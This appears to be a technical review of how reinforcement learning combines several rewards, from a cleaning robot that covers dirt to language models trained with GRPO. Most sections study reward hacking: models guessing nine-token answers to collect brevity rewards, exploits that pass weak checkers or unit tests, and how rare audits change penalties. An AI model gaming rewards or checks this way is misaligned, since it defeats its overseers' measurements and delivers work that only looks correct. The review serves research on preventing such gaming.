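| What happens to the unit | Proxy gain | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
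| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy gain equals the true reward plus the cost, so the totals for an episode must satisfy

proxy = true + cost

Leaving aside the movement bonus and discounting, the second agent's total reward is therefore

proxy − 2 × cost = true − cost

With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, it would equal the true reward. The agent gets no signal labelled "true reward", but the designer has to observe every relevant event to calculate the cost, so the agent in effect observes the true goal in full.

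The identity also requires the designer to know every exploit in advance. Suppose a bug let the robot push dirt off the edge of the grid. Each unit pushed off would add one to the proxy and nothing to the true reward or the cost, so the identity would become

proxy = true + cost + unlisted exploits

Osei proposes a version with a hard cap K on the cost, which would guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K. With the bug, a robot that pushed all four units off the edge would have a proxy gain of 4 and no cost. At K = 0, the formula would give a true reward of at least 4, but the actual reward would be zero. Osei could list every exploit because she had designed the environment, and she acknowledges that other environments may not divide outcomes so neatly.

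Even a known exploit can benefit the robot if the designer misses too many instances of it. If the cost records a share q of the units of dirt that the robot covers, covering a unit earns 1 − 2q on average. This is positive when q is below one half, so a robot without time to deliver all the dirt would gain by covering the rest.

### Did the penalty cause the improvement?

The comparison between Osei's two agents doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because their training also differed. The second agent trained for 60% more episodes. Unlike the first agent, it also learned from 20 demonstration episodes in which a hand-written policy delivered the dirt. These episodes supplied half of every training batch.

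Osei added the demonstrations because a robot exploring at random discovers covering much more easily than delivery, which takes a long sequence of correct actions. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the first agent's level. The penalty was still in place, so it evidently could not sustain the improvement by itself.

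The demonstrations alone would probably not have been enough either. The proxy gives the same reward for covering a unit of dirt as for picking one up, and covering is quicker, so an agent trained without the penalty would still have a reason to cover dirt. A fair test would require training four agents for the same number of episodes: one with both the penalty and demonstrations, one with only the penalty, one with only demonstrations, and one with neither. It would also need more than one layout and more than one final test episode per agent, which is all Osei reports.

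Some of the figures conflict. The first agent's final reading of 23 means three units had disappeared from view, but Osei counts a proxy gain of only two when she checks the identity. She also states that the second agent neither concealed nor abandoned dirt. But its cost was 1 and it covered nothing, so by her definition it was still carrying a unit when the episode ended. These discrepancies don't affect the proof, but they make the reported behaviour less certain.

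### Earlier tests with a hidden performance score

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues hid the true goal more thoroughly. Their agents received one reward for a main task and another for limiting their impact on the surroundings, but the researchers judged them by a separate performance score that the agents never saw. They compared several rules based on lexicographic orderings with ordinary Q-learning on the main reward alone.

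In the Doors task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for each step. It can go straight through some doors or take a longer corridor. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for leaving a door open.

| Route | Main reward | Impact reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doors, leaving them open | 44 | −1 | 34 or lower |
| Through the doors, closing them | 42 | 0 | 42 |
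| Along the corridor | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An agent trained only on the main reward leaves the doors open. An agent that adds the main and impact rewards with equal weights also leaves them open, because doing so scores 43 points and closing them scores 42. The agent closes the doors if it ranks impact first, or if it uses a weighted sum with a weight above 2 on impact.

The impact reward depends on *changes* in the surroundings, so the agent loses a point when it opens a door and regains it when it closes the door. If the agent instead lost a point for every step with a door open, closing the doors afterwards would not cancel the loss. The corridor would then rank first, with a hidden score of 40 instead of 42.

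A second task asks the agent to deliver two bottles. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of three squares along the way, or about 27% in total. In one version a dropped bottle breaks, and the hidden score falls by 50 points for each bottle left on the ground. Making two trips avoids the risk but takes eight extra steps. An agent that strictly ranks impact first makes two trips, while one that uses a weighted sum does so only if impact has a weight of roughly 21 or more. A weight that works for the doors would therefore fail badly with the bottles.

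Both examples favour the ranking, because only the impact reward steers the agent towards a higher hidden score. The researchers wrote the impact measure and the hidden score for the same small tasks. The agent never saw the true goal, so its top objective was also a proxy, though a well-chosen one. Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy value estimates interfered with the non-linear rules, a problem that later work on training examined more closely.

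### Replacing the threshold with a curve

Later experiments used the same tasks to compare a thresholded ordering with functions related to soft maximin. The most successful function transforms each objective's value x before adding the results:

- ln(x + 1) if x is positive
- 1 − e⁻ˣ if x is zero or negative

A gain of two points becomes about 1.1, while a loss of two points becomes about −6.4. Losses therefore count more than gains, but no objective has absolute priority. As before, the agents had no access to the hidden performance score.

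Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times. With the original rewards, the thresholded agent performed optimally after training in all four tasks. The agent using the curved function matched it in three but did poorly in the fourth, which involves pushing a box without trapping it in a corner.

In the breakable bottles environment, the agent with the curved function did better during training. In some runs, the thresholded agent stopped improving on deliveries at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around episode 4,000. While its impact estimate was below the threshold, it mostly ignored deliveries, and random exploration made any route to the destination look too risky, so it could stop doing anything useful. The agent with the curved function always gave deliveries some weight.

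The researchers tested this explanation by rounding the values before applying the curve. Coarser rounding made the curved function behave more like a threshold, and it performed worse with the breakable bottles. The result supports the idea that an agent learns faster when every improvement changes its score.

They had also expected the curved function to do better when designers misjudged the size of a reward. They multiplied the impact reward by factors from 0.01 to 100 and compared the agents in 16 rescaled tasks. The curved function did better in five and worse in two, so the evidence was mixed. The thresholded agent had an advantage because its threshold had been tuned for the original tasks.

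Because the curved function allows trade-offs, a large enough reward can still distract the agent. In a separate task, an agent had to balance food and water and could also collect gold. When a visit to the gold was worth 16 times as much as one to the food, an agent with the curved function spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps on the gold, compared with 40 for an agent whose utility levelled off for positive values. The first agent gave up only a little food and water, which may be what a designer wants if gold has real value, but the same flexibility is a weakness if gold is a proxy.

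El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, use another smooth rule for robot control. They rate each objective from 0 to 1 and combine two ratings x and y with a power mean:

((xᵖ + yᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is an ordinary average, and as p becomes more negative it approaches the lower of the two ratings. Designers can give the true goal priority by raising the proxy's rating before combining the two ratings, for example by replacing the proxy rating y with (y + 1)/2, which keeps it above one half. If the rule is close to taking the minimum, the agent has little reason to improve the proxy until the true goal's rating reaches one half.

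A high combined rating also guarantees a minimum rating for each objective. At p = −2, a combined rating of 0.9 means that neither rating can be below about 0.83. (The paper gives 0.38, but its formula gives 0.83.) This minimum applies to the adjusted ratings, so it protects the true goal only if the rating measures that goal correctly. El Mabsout and colleagues report that their algorithm was up to 500% more sample-efficient than Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method for continuous control, which would mean learning from about one sixth as much experience. Because their agents saw all their rewards, this result concerns learning speed and doesn't show how the algorithm handles missing observations.

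### Weighted sums and the trade-offs they miss

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested whether the convex-hull limit appears in practice. In the first task, a submarine chooses among ten treasures. More distant treasures are worth more, but the submarine loses a point for each step. Every treasure is the best choice for some preference between value and time, but most lie in a concave part of the trade-off curve, where no weighted sum can select them.

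Shah and Jeewa trained Q-learning agents with 11 weightings and averaged the results over ten trials. The weighted sums found two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. The Chebyshev function, which can in principle select points inside the dent, found only three. An algorithm that learns a set of undominated policies at once found nine.

The Chebyshev result shows that an agent may learn far fewer solutions than a rule can reach in theory. With both functions, agents found some solutions during training and later lost them. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the functions favour certain regions of the solution space. For the Chebyshev function, another likely cause is that the Bellman equation can fail to hold under non-linear rules.

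The ranking of the methods reversed in a larger task, where an agent moved through four rooms collecting three kinds of object. Shah and Jeewa measured the volume of outcomes that each set of solutions dominates, so a larger number is better. Weighted sums scored 71.4 and the Chebyshev function 49. The algorithm that had found nine treasures could not handle a task of this size.

These agents observed every reward, and neither task has a hidden true goal. The study also omits lexicographic rules. It is mainly relevant to designers who want a compromise between the true goal and the proxy.

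### The missing experiment

Skalse and colleagues compared ordering-based and constrained methods in benchmarks, but their agents saw both rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues made rewards visible as little as 5% of the time, but their agents added the rewards together. A direct test would combine the two designs.

Osei's grid would be a convenient starting point because a program can calculate the true reward exactly while hiding it from the agent. Researchers could show the agent 100%, 50%, 20%, 5% or 1% of the true-goal rewards. At each level, they could compare random checks, a camera that covers fixed squares, and a supervisor the agent can avoid. All agents would need the same demonstrations, number of episodes and way of handling missing rewards.

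The comparison should include at least five rules:

- the proxy alone
- a weighted sum tuned at full coverage
- a weighted sum whose true-goal weight increases as coverage falls
- a ranking with a small slack
- a threshold applied within each episode

Running each setting 20 times would take 1,500 runs. Researchers would have to choose weights, slack and thresholds using only the rewards the agent observes, because a designer who could observe only part of the true goal could not tune them on all of it. They would then judge every agent on its complete true-goal return and on its worst episodes.

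Comparing the ranking with the two weighted sums would help explain any advantage it has. If the fixed weight failed at 5% coverage but the adjusted weight did as well as the ranking, the ranking's advantage would be that designers don't need to know the coverage. If the ranking still did better under random checks, strict priority itself would probably be helping the agent learn.

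## Does the comparison hold for language models trained on several rewards?

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and another for short ones. If a program can check the answers, every attempt gets a reward close to the true goal. Experiments of this kind therefore compare the rules for combining rewards under favourable conditions. Adding the rewards together still fails in many of these experiments, partly because of the training algorithm.

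### How several rewards become one update

The experiments mostly use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*, which compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight responses receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the two have advantages of +1.73 and the other six have advantages of −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With several rewards, developers usually add them and apply the formula to the total.

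In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a *primary* reward, such as correctness, is harder to earn than an *auxiliary* one, such as brevity. They call it multi-reward hacking when the policy that maximizes the combined reward gets less true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. This can happen even if each reward is sensible by itself.

### Why the easier reward wins

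In their model, a response either pursues the auxiliary reward, for example by guessing a short answer, pursues the primary reward by working through the problem, or earns nothing. The *compatibility* η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and the *primary success rate* ρ is the chance that an attempt at the primary reward succeeds when it doesn't earn both.

| Rewards earned | Auxiliary behaviour | Primary behaviour |
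|---|---|---|
| Both | η | η |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Li and colleagues call a rule symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the total. They prove that if a symmetric rule pays for either reward alone, and η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary behaviour to 1 from any starting point. The proof runs roughly as follows:

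1. Both behaviours earn both rewards equally often. Otherwise, the auxiliary behaviour always earns one reward, while the primary behaviour earns one only with probability ρ.
2. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary behaviour has a higher average advantage than the primary one.
3. Advantages average to zero over the whole policy. The behaviour that earns nothing therefore has a negative average advantage and dies out.
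4. Of the two that remain, the auxiliary behaviour has the positive average advantage, so it takes over.

The theorem uses the average update, ignoring randomness in which responses the model samples, and describes only where training ends. In one calculation with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the policy starts with 45% primary and 5% auxiliary behaviour. The primary behaviour becomes more common at first, and the auxiliary behaviour takes 10,235 updates to reach 99%.

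With equal weights, the auxiliary behaviour really does have the higher expected total. The theorem therefore describes training that succeeds at a badly weighted objective. If the weights are w_P on the primary reward and w_A on the auxiliary one, the expected totals are

auxiliary behaviour: w_A + ηw_P

primary behaviour: ηw_A + (η + (1 − η)ρ)w_P

The second minus the first is

(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A)

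so the sum favours the primary behaviour only if

ρw_P > w_A

If no response can earn both rewards and the model solves the task 5% of the time, the primary reward must have more than 20 times the weight of the auxiliary one. As with the cleaning robot, missing observations raise the required ratio. If a checker detects only one success in five, the ratio must exceed 100.

### What GRPO does to a weight

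This ratio rule holds exactly for policy gradient methods that use the true expected rewards and for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but not for standard GRPO. Li and colleagues calculated standard GRPO's average updates for groups of eight responses with η = 0. The table converts their results into the value that w_P / w_A must exceed.

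| Success rate ρ | Ratio rule | GRPO, from 85% primary behaviour | GRPO, from 60% auxiliary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | No ratio up to 1,000 works |
| 0.2 | 5 | No ratio up to 1,000 works | No ratio up to 1,000 works |

GRPO tolerates a brevity reward better than the ratio rule does on easy tasks and much worse on hard ones, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight responses are wrong and two of them are short. The short ones receive a reward of w_A and the rest receive nothing, so the short ones get an advantage of +1.73 whether w_A is 1 or 0.001. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups contain no correct response even if every response is a serious attempt, and the model learns only to be brief from those groups.

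### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' remedy, *trust-anchored gating*, pays the auxiliary reward only to responses that have earned the primary one. With two rewards worth 0 or 1, a response earns

R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The primary behaviour's expected reward exceeds the auxiliary behaviour's by

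(1 − η)ρ / (1 + λ)

This is positive whenever ρ is above zero and η is below 1, so designers don't need to know how hard the task is. When every answer in a group is wrong, they now all get the same reward and cause no update. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the primary behaviour from any starting point, for any positive λ.

The gate can't help a model that almost never succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and give the model nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, reports that a correctness gate stopped the hacking in its project because partial credit let a meaningful share of attempts pass the gate. For harder tasks, it recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

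Gating also differs from a lexicographic ordering. When two answers are both wrong, an ordering ranks the shorter one higher, while the gate scores them equally. More importantly, the gate can trade accuracy for brevity. Suppose a long method is right 90% of the time and a short method 60% of the time. At λ = 1, the long method's average reward is 0.45 and the short method's is 0.6, so the gate ranks the short method higher, while an ordering ranks the long one higher.

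The two-behaviour model can't show this trade-off, because it gives both behaviours the same chance of earning both rewards. In general, the best policy for a gated reward keeps at least 1 / (1 + λ) of the highest achievable accuracy. This minimum fraction is half at λ = 1 and about 91% at λ = 0.1.

### Tests on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. Correctness was the primary reward in both settings. The auxiliary reward favored responses under 200 tokens (word fragments) in one setting and negative final answers in the other. The second setting imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative.

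The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 1,498 problems it was not trained on. *Pass@4* is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | pass@4, brevity setting | Mean length in tokens | pass@4, negative setting | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Sum weighted 9 to 1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
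| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Each reward normalised, then added | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Minimum level of the auxiliary reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| Gating, λ = 1 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

In the brevity setting, every rule except gating produced a model that guessed an answer in about nine tokens. Compared with training on correctness alone, gating lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points and made responses 44% shorter. In the negative setting, gating matched correctness-only training, which was the best it could do because the auxiliary reward there had no value.

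The equal sum and the 9-to-1 sum failed for different reasons. The next table shows each trained model's score on both sums, calculated from the single-attempt results in the brevity setting.

| Model trained on | Correct | Short | Score on equal sum | Score on 9-to-1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Equal sum | 20.7% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 9-to-1 sum | 20.0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
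| Gating | 43.8% | 70.5% | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The models that guess score highest on the equal sum, so the rule itself is at fault. They score lowest on the 9-to-1 sum, which ranks the four models sensibly, but training with GRPO didn't produce the better behaviour. The rule that uses the lower of the two rewards failed in a similar way. It rewards only responses that are both correct and short, yet the model trained on it produced them 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the gated model.

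The experiments are therefore better evidence that standard GRPO handles small weights badly than that weighted sums can't protect the primary reward. Li and colleagues tried unequal weights only with standard GRPO, and only up to 9 to 1. Before training, the two models solved 4.8% and 6.8% of the problems in one attempt, so the ratio rule suggests weights of about 21 to 1 and 15 to 1. Dr. GRPO with such weights would have been a stronger competitor to gating, but Li and colleagues tested it only with equal weights.

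The ratio rule is also only a rough guide, because the success rate changes during training. In the negative setting, a ratio of 9 to 1 was enough for the larger model, but the smaller one ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time. The larger model gave negative answers only 0.5% of the time at the start, so it may have become good at the task before it found the loophole.

Varying λ between 0.25 and 4 had little effect on the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy in the brevity setting, which stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness-only training. Standardisation probably explains this too. When every response in a group is correct, the short ones get the same advantage for any positive λ, so a small bonus protects accuracy less than we would expect from the 1 / (1 + λ) limit.

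The programming results were similar. One auxiliary reward went to programs that finished in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. With this reward, the equal sum reduced Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.108, while gating kept it at 0.585, close to the 0.593 from correctness-only training. Another auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. With that reward, gating kept pass@4 at 0.595 and cut the mean running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the gated model replaced a slow nested loop with a method that reads the data once.

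Gating's lead was smaller for two Llama models in the brevity setting. Correctness-only training reached 76.6% accuracy on both, while gating reached 65.7% on one and 62.7% on the other. Several other rules ended between 55% and 62%, and the constrained method kept accuracy above 60% on both. These models could often reason within the length limit, so training for brevity didn't always reduce them to guessing.

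*H²R* (2026) also supports gating, using a different secondary reward. It gives a correct solution 0.6 points plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning process, and a wrong solution nothing. With this gate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 45.65% accuracy, compared with 41.30% for a softer gate and 39.13% for none. The share of wrong answers with high process scores was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2% respectively. The accuracy figures equal 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the test set may have been small, which makes the change in process scores the more convincing result.

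### Which reward should control the gate?

A designer who knows which reward stands for the true goal can have that reward control the gate. Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose without that knowledge. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure its *drift*, meaning how unlikely the copy's responses are under the original model. The reward whose copy drifts least per token controls the gate. The idea is that exploits, such as giving the same negative number every time, look nothing like the model's normal output.

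This method picked correctness in all eight reported combinations of model and setting for the Qwen models. The auxiliary rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness did. The lowest ratio was for Qwen3-4B in the negative setting, where drift was 1.46 for negative answers and 0.52 for correctness. The margin isn't very wide, since the drift for correctness was 1.01 in that model's brevity setting.

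Drift measures how unusual a behaviour is, which is a poor guide to its value. In the three-behaviour model, a copy that has fully adopted a behaviour drifts by −ln p, where p is how often the original model showed that behaviour. Suppose 90% of responses already follow a polite template and 5% solve the problem by a sound method. The drift is 0.11 for the template and 3.0 for the sound method, so the procedure would choose politeness. It would also choose a broken checker that rejects every response, because equal rewards cause no updates and therefore no drift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal.

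### Normalising each reward

Other researchers change how GRPO combines rewards without giving any reward priority. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO mostly optimises whichever reward varies most. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

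One test used translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. One output scored 0.99 for readability but was in simple English, so it was useless as a translation. MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A language model not used in training rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

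In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise each reward separately, then rescale the totals across the whole training batch. They point out that GRPO discards information. With two responses, GRPO produces the same advantages for reward totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2, although a response that earns both rewards should give a stronger signal. In tests where a small model called software tools, their method raised its average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

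These results seem to conflict with the collapse of MO-GRPO in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the tasks were different. Liu and colleagues' main mathematics models already solved most problems in one of the benchmarks, and the length limit was 4,000 tokens instead of 200, so correct answers could earn both rewards much more often. In Li and colleagues' calculations, MO-GRPO also keeps to the primary behaviour if compatibility is high enough and training starts from a good policy. Separate normalisation suits rewards that designers value equally and a model can satisfy together, but it doesn't set a priority between them when the model can't satisfy both.

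Liu and colleagues also found that weights were an unreliable way to set priorities. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, which is equivalent to Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 1. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

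| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only gating combined with separate normalisation beat the untrained model's accuracy. On the four other mathematics benchmarks, gating lowered GRPO's accuracy on three and left it unchanged on one. It raised GDPO's accuracy on two, left it unchanged on one and slightly lowered it on one. Once the reward was gated, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of long responses, so the weight again controlled response length.

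### Constrained training

The "minimum level" row in Li and colleagues' results comes from their adaptation of a constrained method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains on

R_P + νR_A

where ν is a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0.5 and enforces the requirement that at least half of the responses earn the auxiliary reward. In the brevity setting, the share of short responses soon passed one half, and ν reached zero within about 20 steps. Training then continued on correctness alone, but the Qwen models still ended with nine-token guesses. Presumably they had almost stopped producing long solutions, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces.

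This is weak evidence against constraints in general, because the limit enforced brevity. A designer who cares most about correctness would maximise brevity while requiring a minimum level of correctness. This method would still use a weighted sum at each update, so with standard GRPO it could have the same problem in groups without a correct answer. But its multiplier would rise as accuracy fell, instead of dropping to zero.

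### A "lexicographic" reward that ranks the wrong way

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research proposals and describes its reward as lexicographic. Another model judges each proposal on nine yes-or-no criteria, of which five are primary, including feasibility and method, and four are secondary, including writing and length. According to the printed formula, a proposal that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other proposal earns one point for each criterion it meets, primary or secondary.

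This formula gives less reward once the primary criteria are nearly complete. The last column shows an alternative that does rank the primary criteria first. It follows the earlier rule for imitating an ordering. Any primary weight above 4 is enough, because the secondary total has a range of 4 and the smallest primary difference is 1.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Printed reward | 5 × primary + secondary |
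|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

A proposal that fails two primary criteria earns the highest possible reward, 7, while a perfect proposal earns 5. The explanation beside the formula describes the same two cases, so a simple misprint is unlikely, though the code may differ from the formula.

The trained model did improve on the original, perhaps because the flaw in the reward seldom mattered. After one round of feedback, its proposals met an average of 3.2 primary criteria, compared with 2.7 for the original model given the same kind of feedback. When a proposal meets fewer than four primary criteria, the reward as printed is an ordinary sum of all nine criteria. These averages come from a different judge than the one used in training, so they give only a rough idea of how often training reached the faulty part of the reward. Either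 way, the improvement isn't evidence for lexicographic rewards.

### When the primary reward can be gamed

All the gated runs by Li and colleagues used correctness to control the gate, and their method assumes that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut. Unit tests may not meet this condition, because a program can pass them without solving the task. Suppose an exploit passes the tests with probability e and always earns the auxiliary reward, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability ρ and never earns it. The gate then favours the exploit if

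e > ρ / (1 + λ)

When honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, a weighted sum with λ = 1 favours an exploit that passes only 3% of the time, because the exploit also collects the auxiliary reward. A strict ordering is slightly safer, since it favours the exploit only if the exploit passes more than 5% of the time. Under both methods, hard tasks are the most vulnerable, because honest attempts rarely earn any reward.

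*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this problem with a deliberately weak checker. A language model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the checker checks only the last pair. Random guessing gets the last pair right one time in four and all six pairs right one time in 4,096. The checker passes every correct answer, but also every wrong answer whose last pair is right. A gate or ranking that relies on this checker alone cannot distinguish these wrong answers from correct ones, so the proposed correction uses audits that reveal whether the whole answer is correct.

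When audits are rare, penalties must be large. Suppose an exploit always passes the checker and earns the auxiliary reward, and audits catch 5% of exploits. With the same success rate and λ, each caught exploit must lose more than 18.5 points, compared with the one point a short correct answer earns. Standard GRPO would change this calculation because it rescales the rewards in every group.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) instead trains a model to detect exploits and reduces the reward of suspicious responses. Among responses with high original rewards, genuine ones kept 78–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%. Making the reduction stricter helped up to a point, after which it lowered the rewards of genuine responses too much.

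That separation may still be too small for a hard task. An exploit that always passes and keeps 6% of its reward averages 0.06. An honest attempt that succeeds 5% of the time and keeps 80% averages 0.04, so training would still favour the exploit. If the honest attempt succeeded 10% of the time, it would average 0.08, and training would favour it instead.
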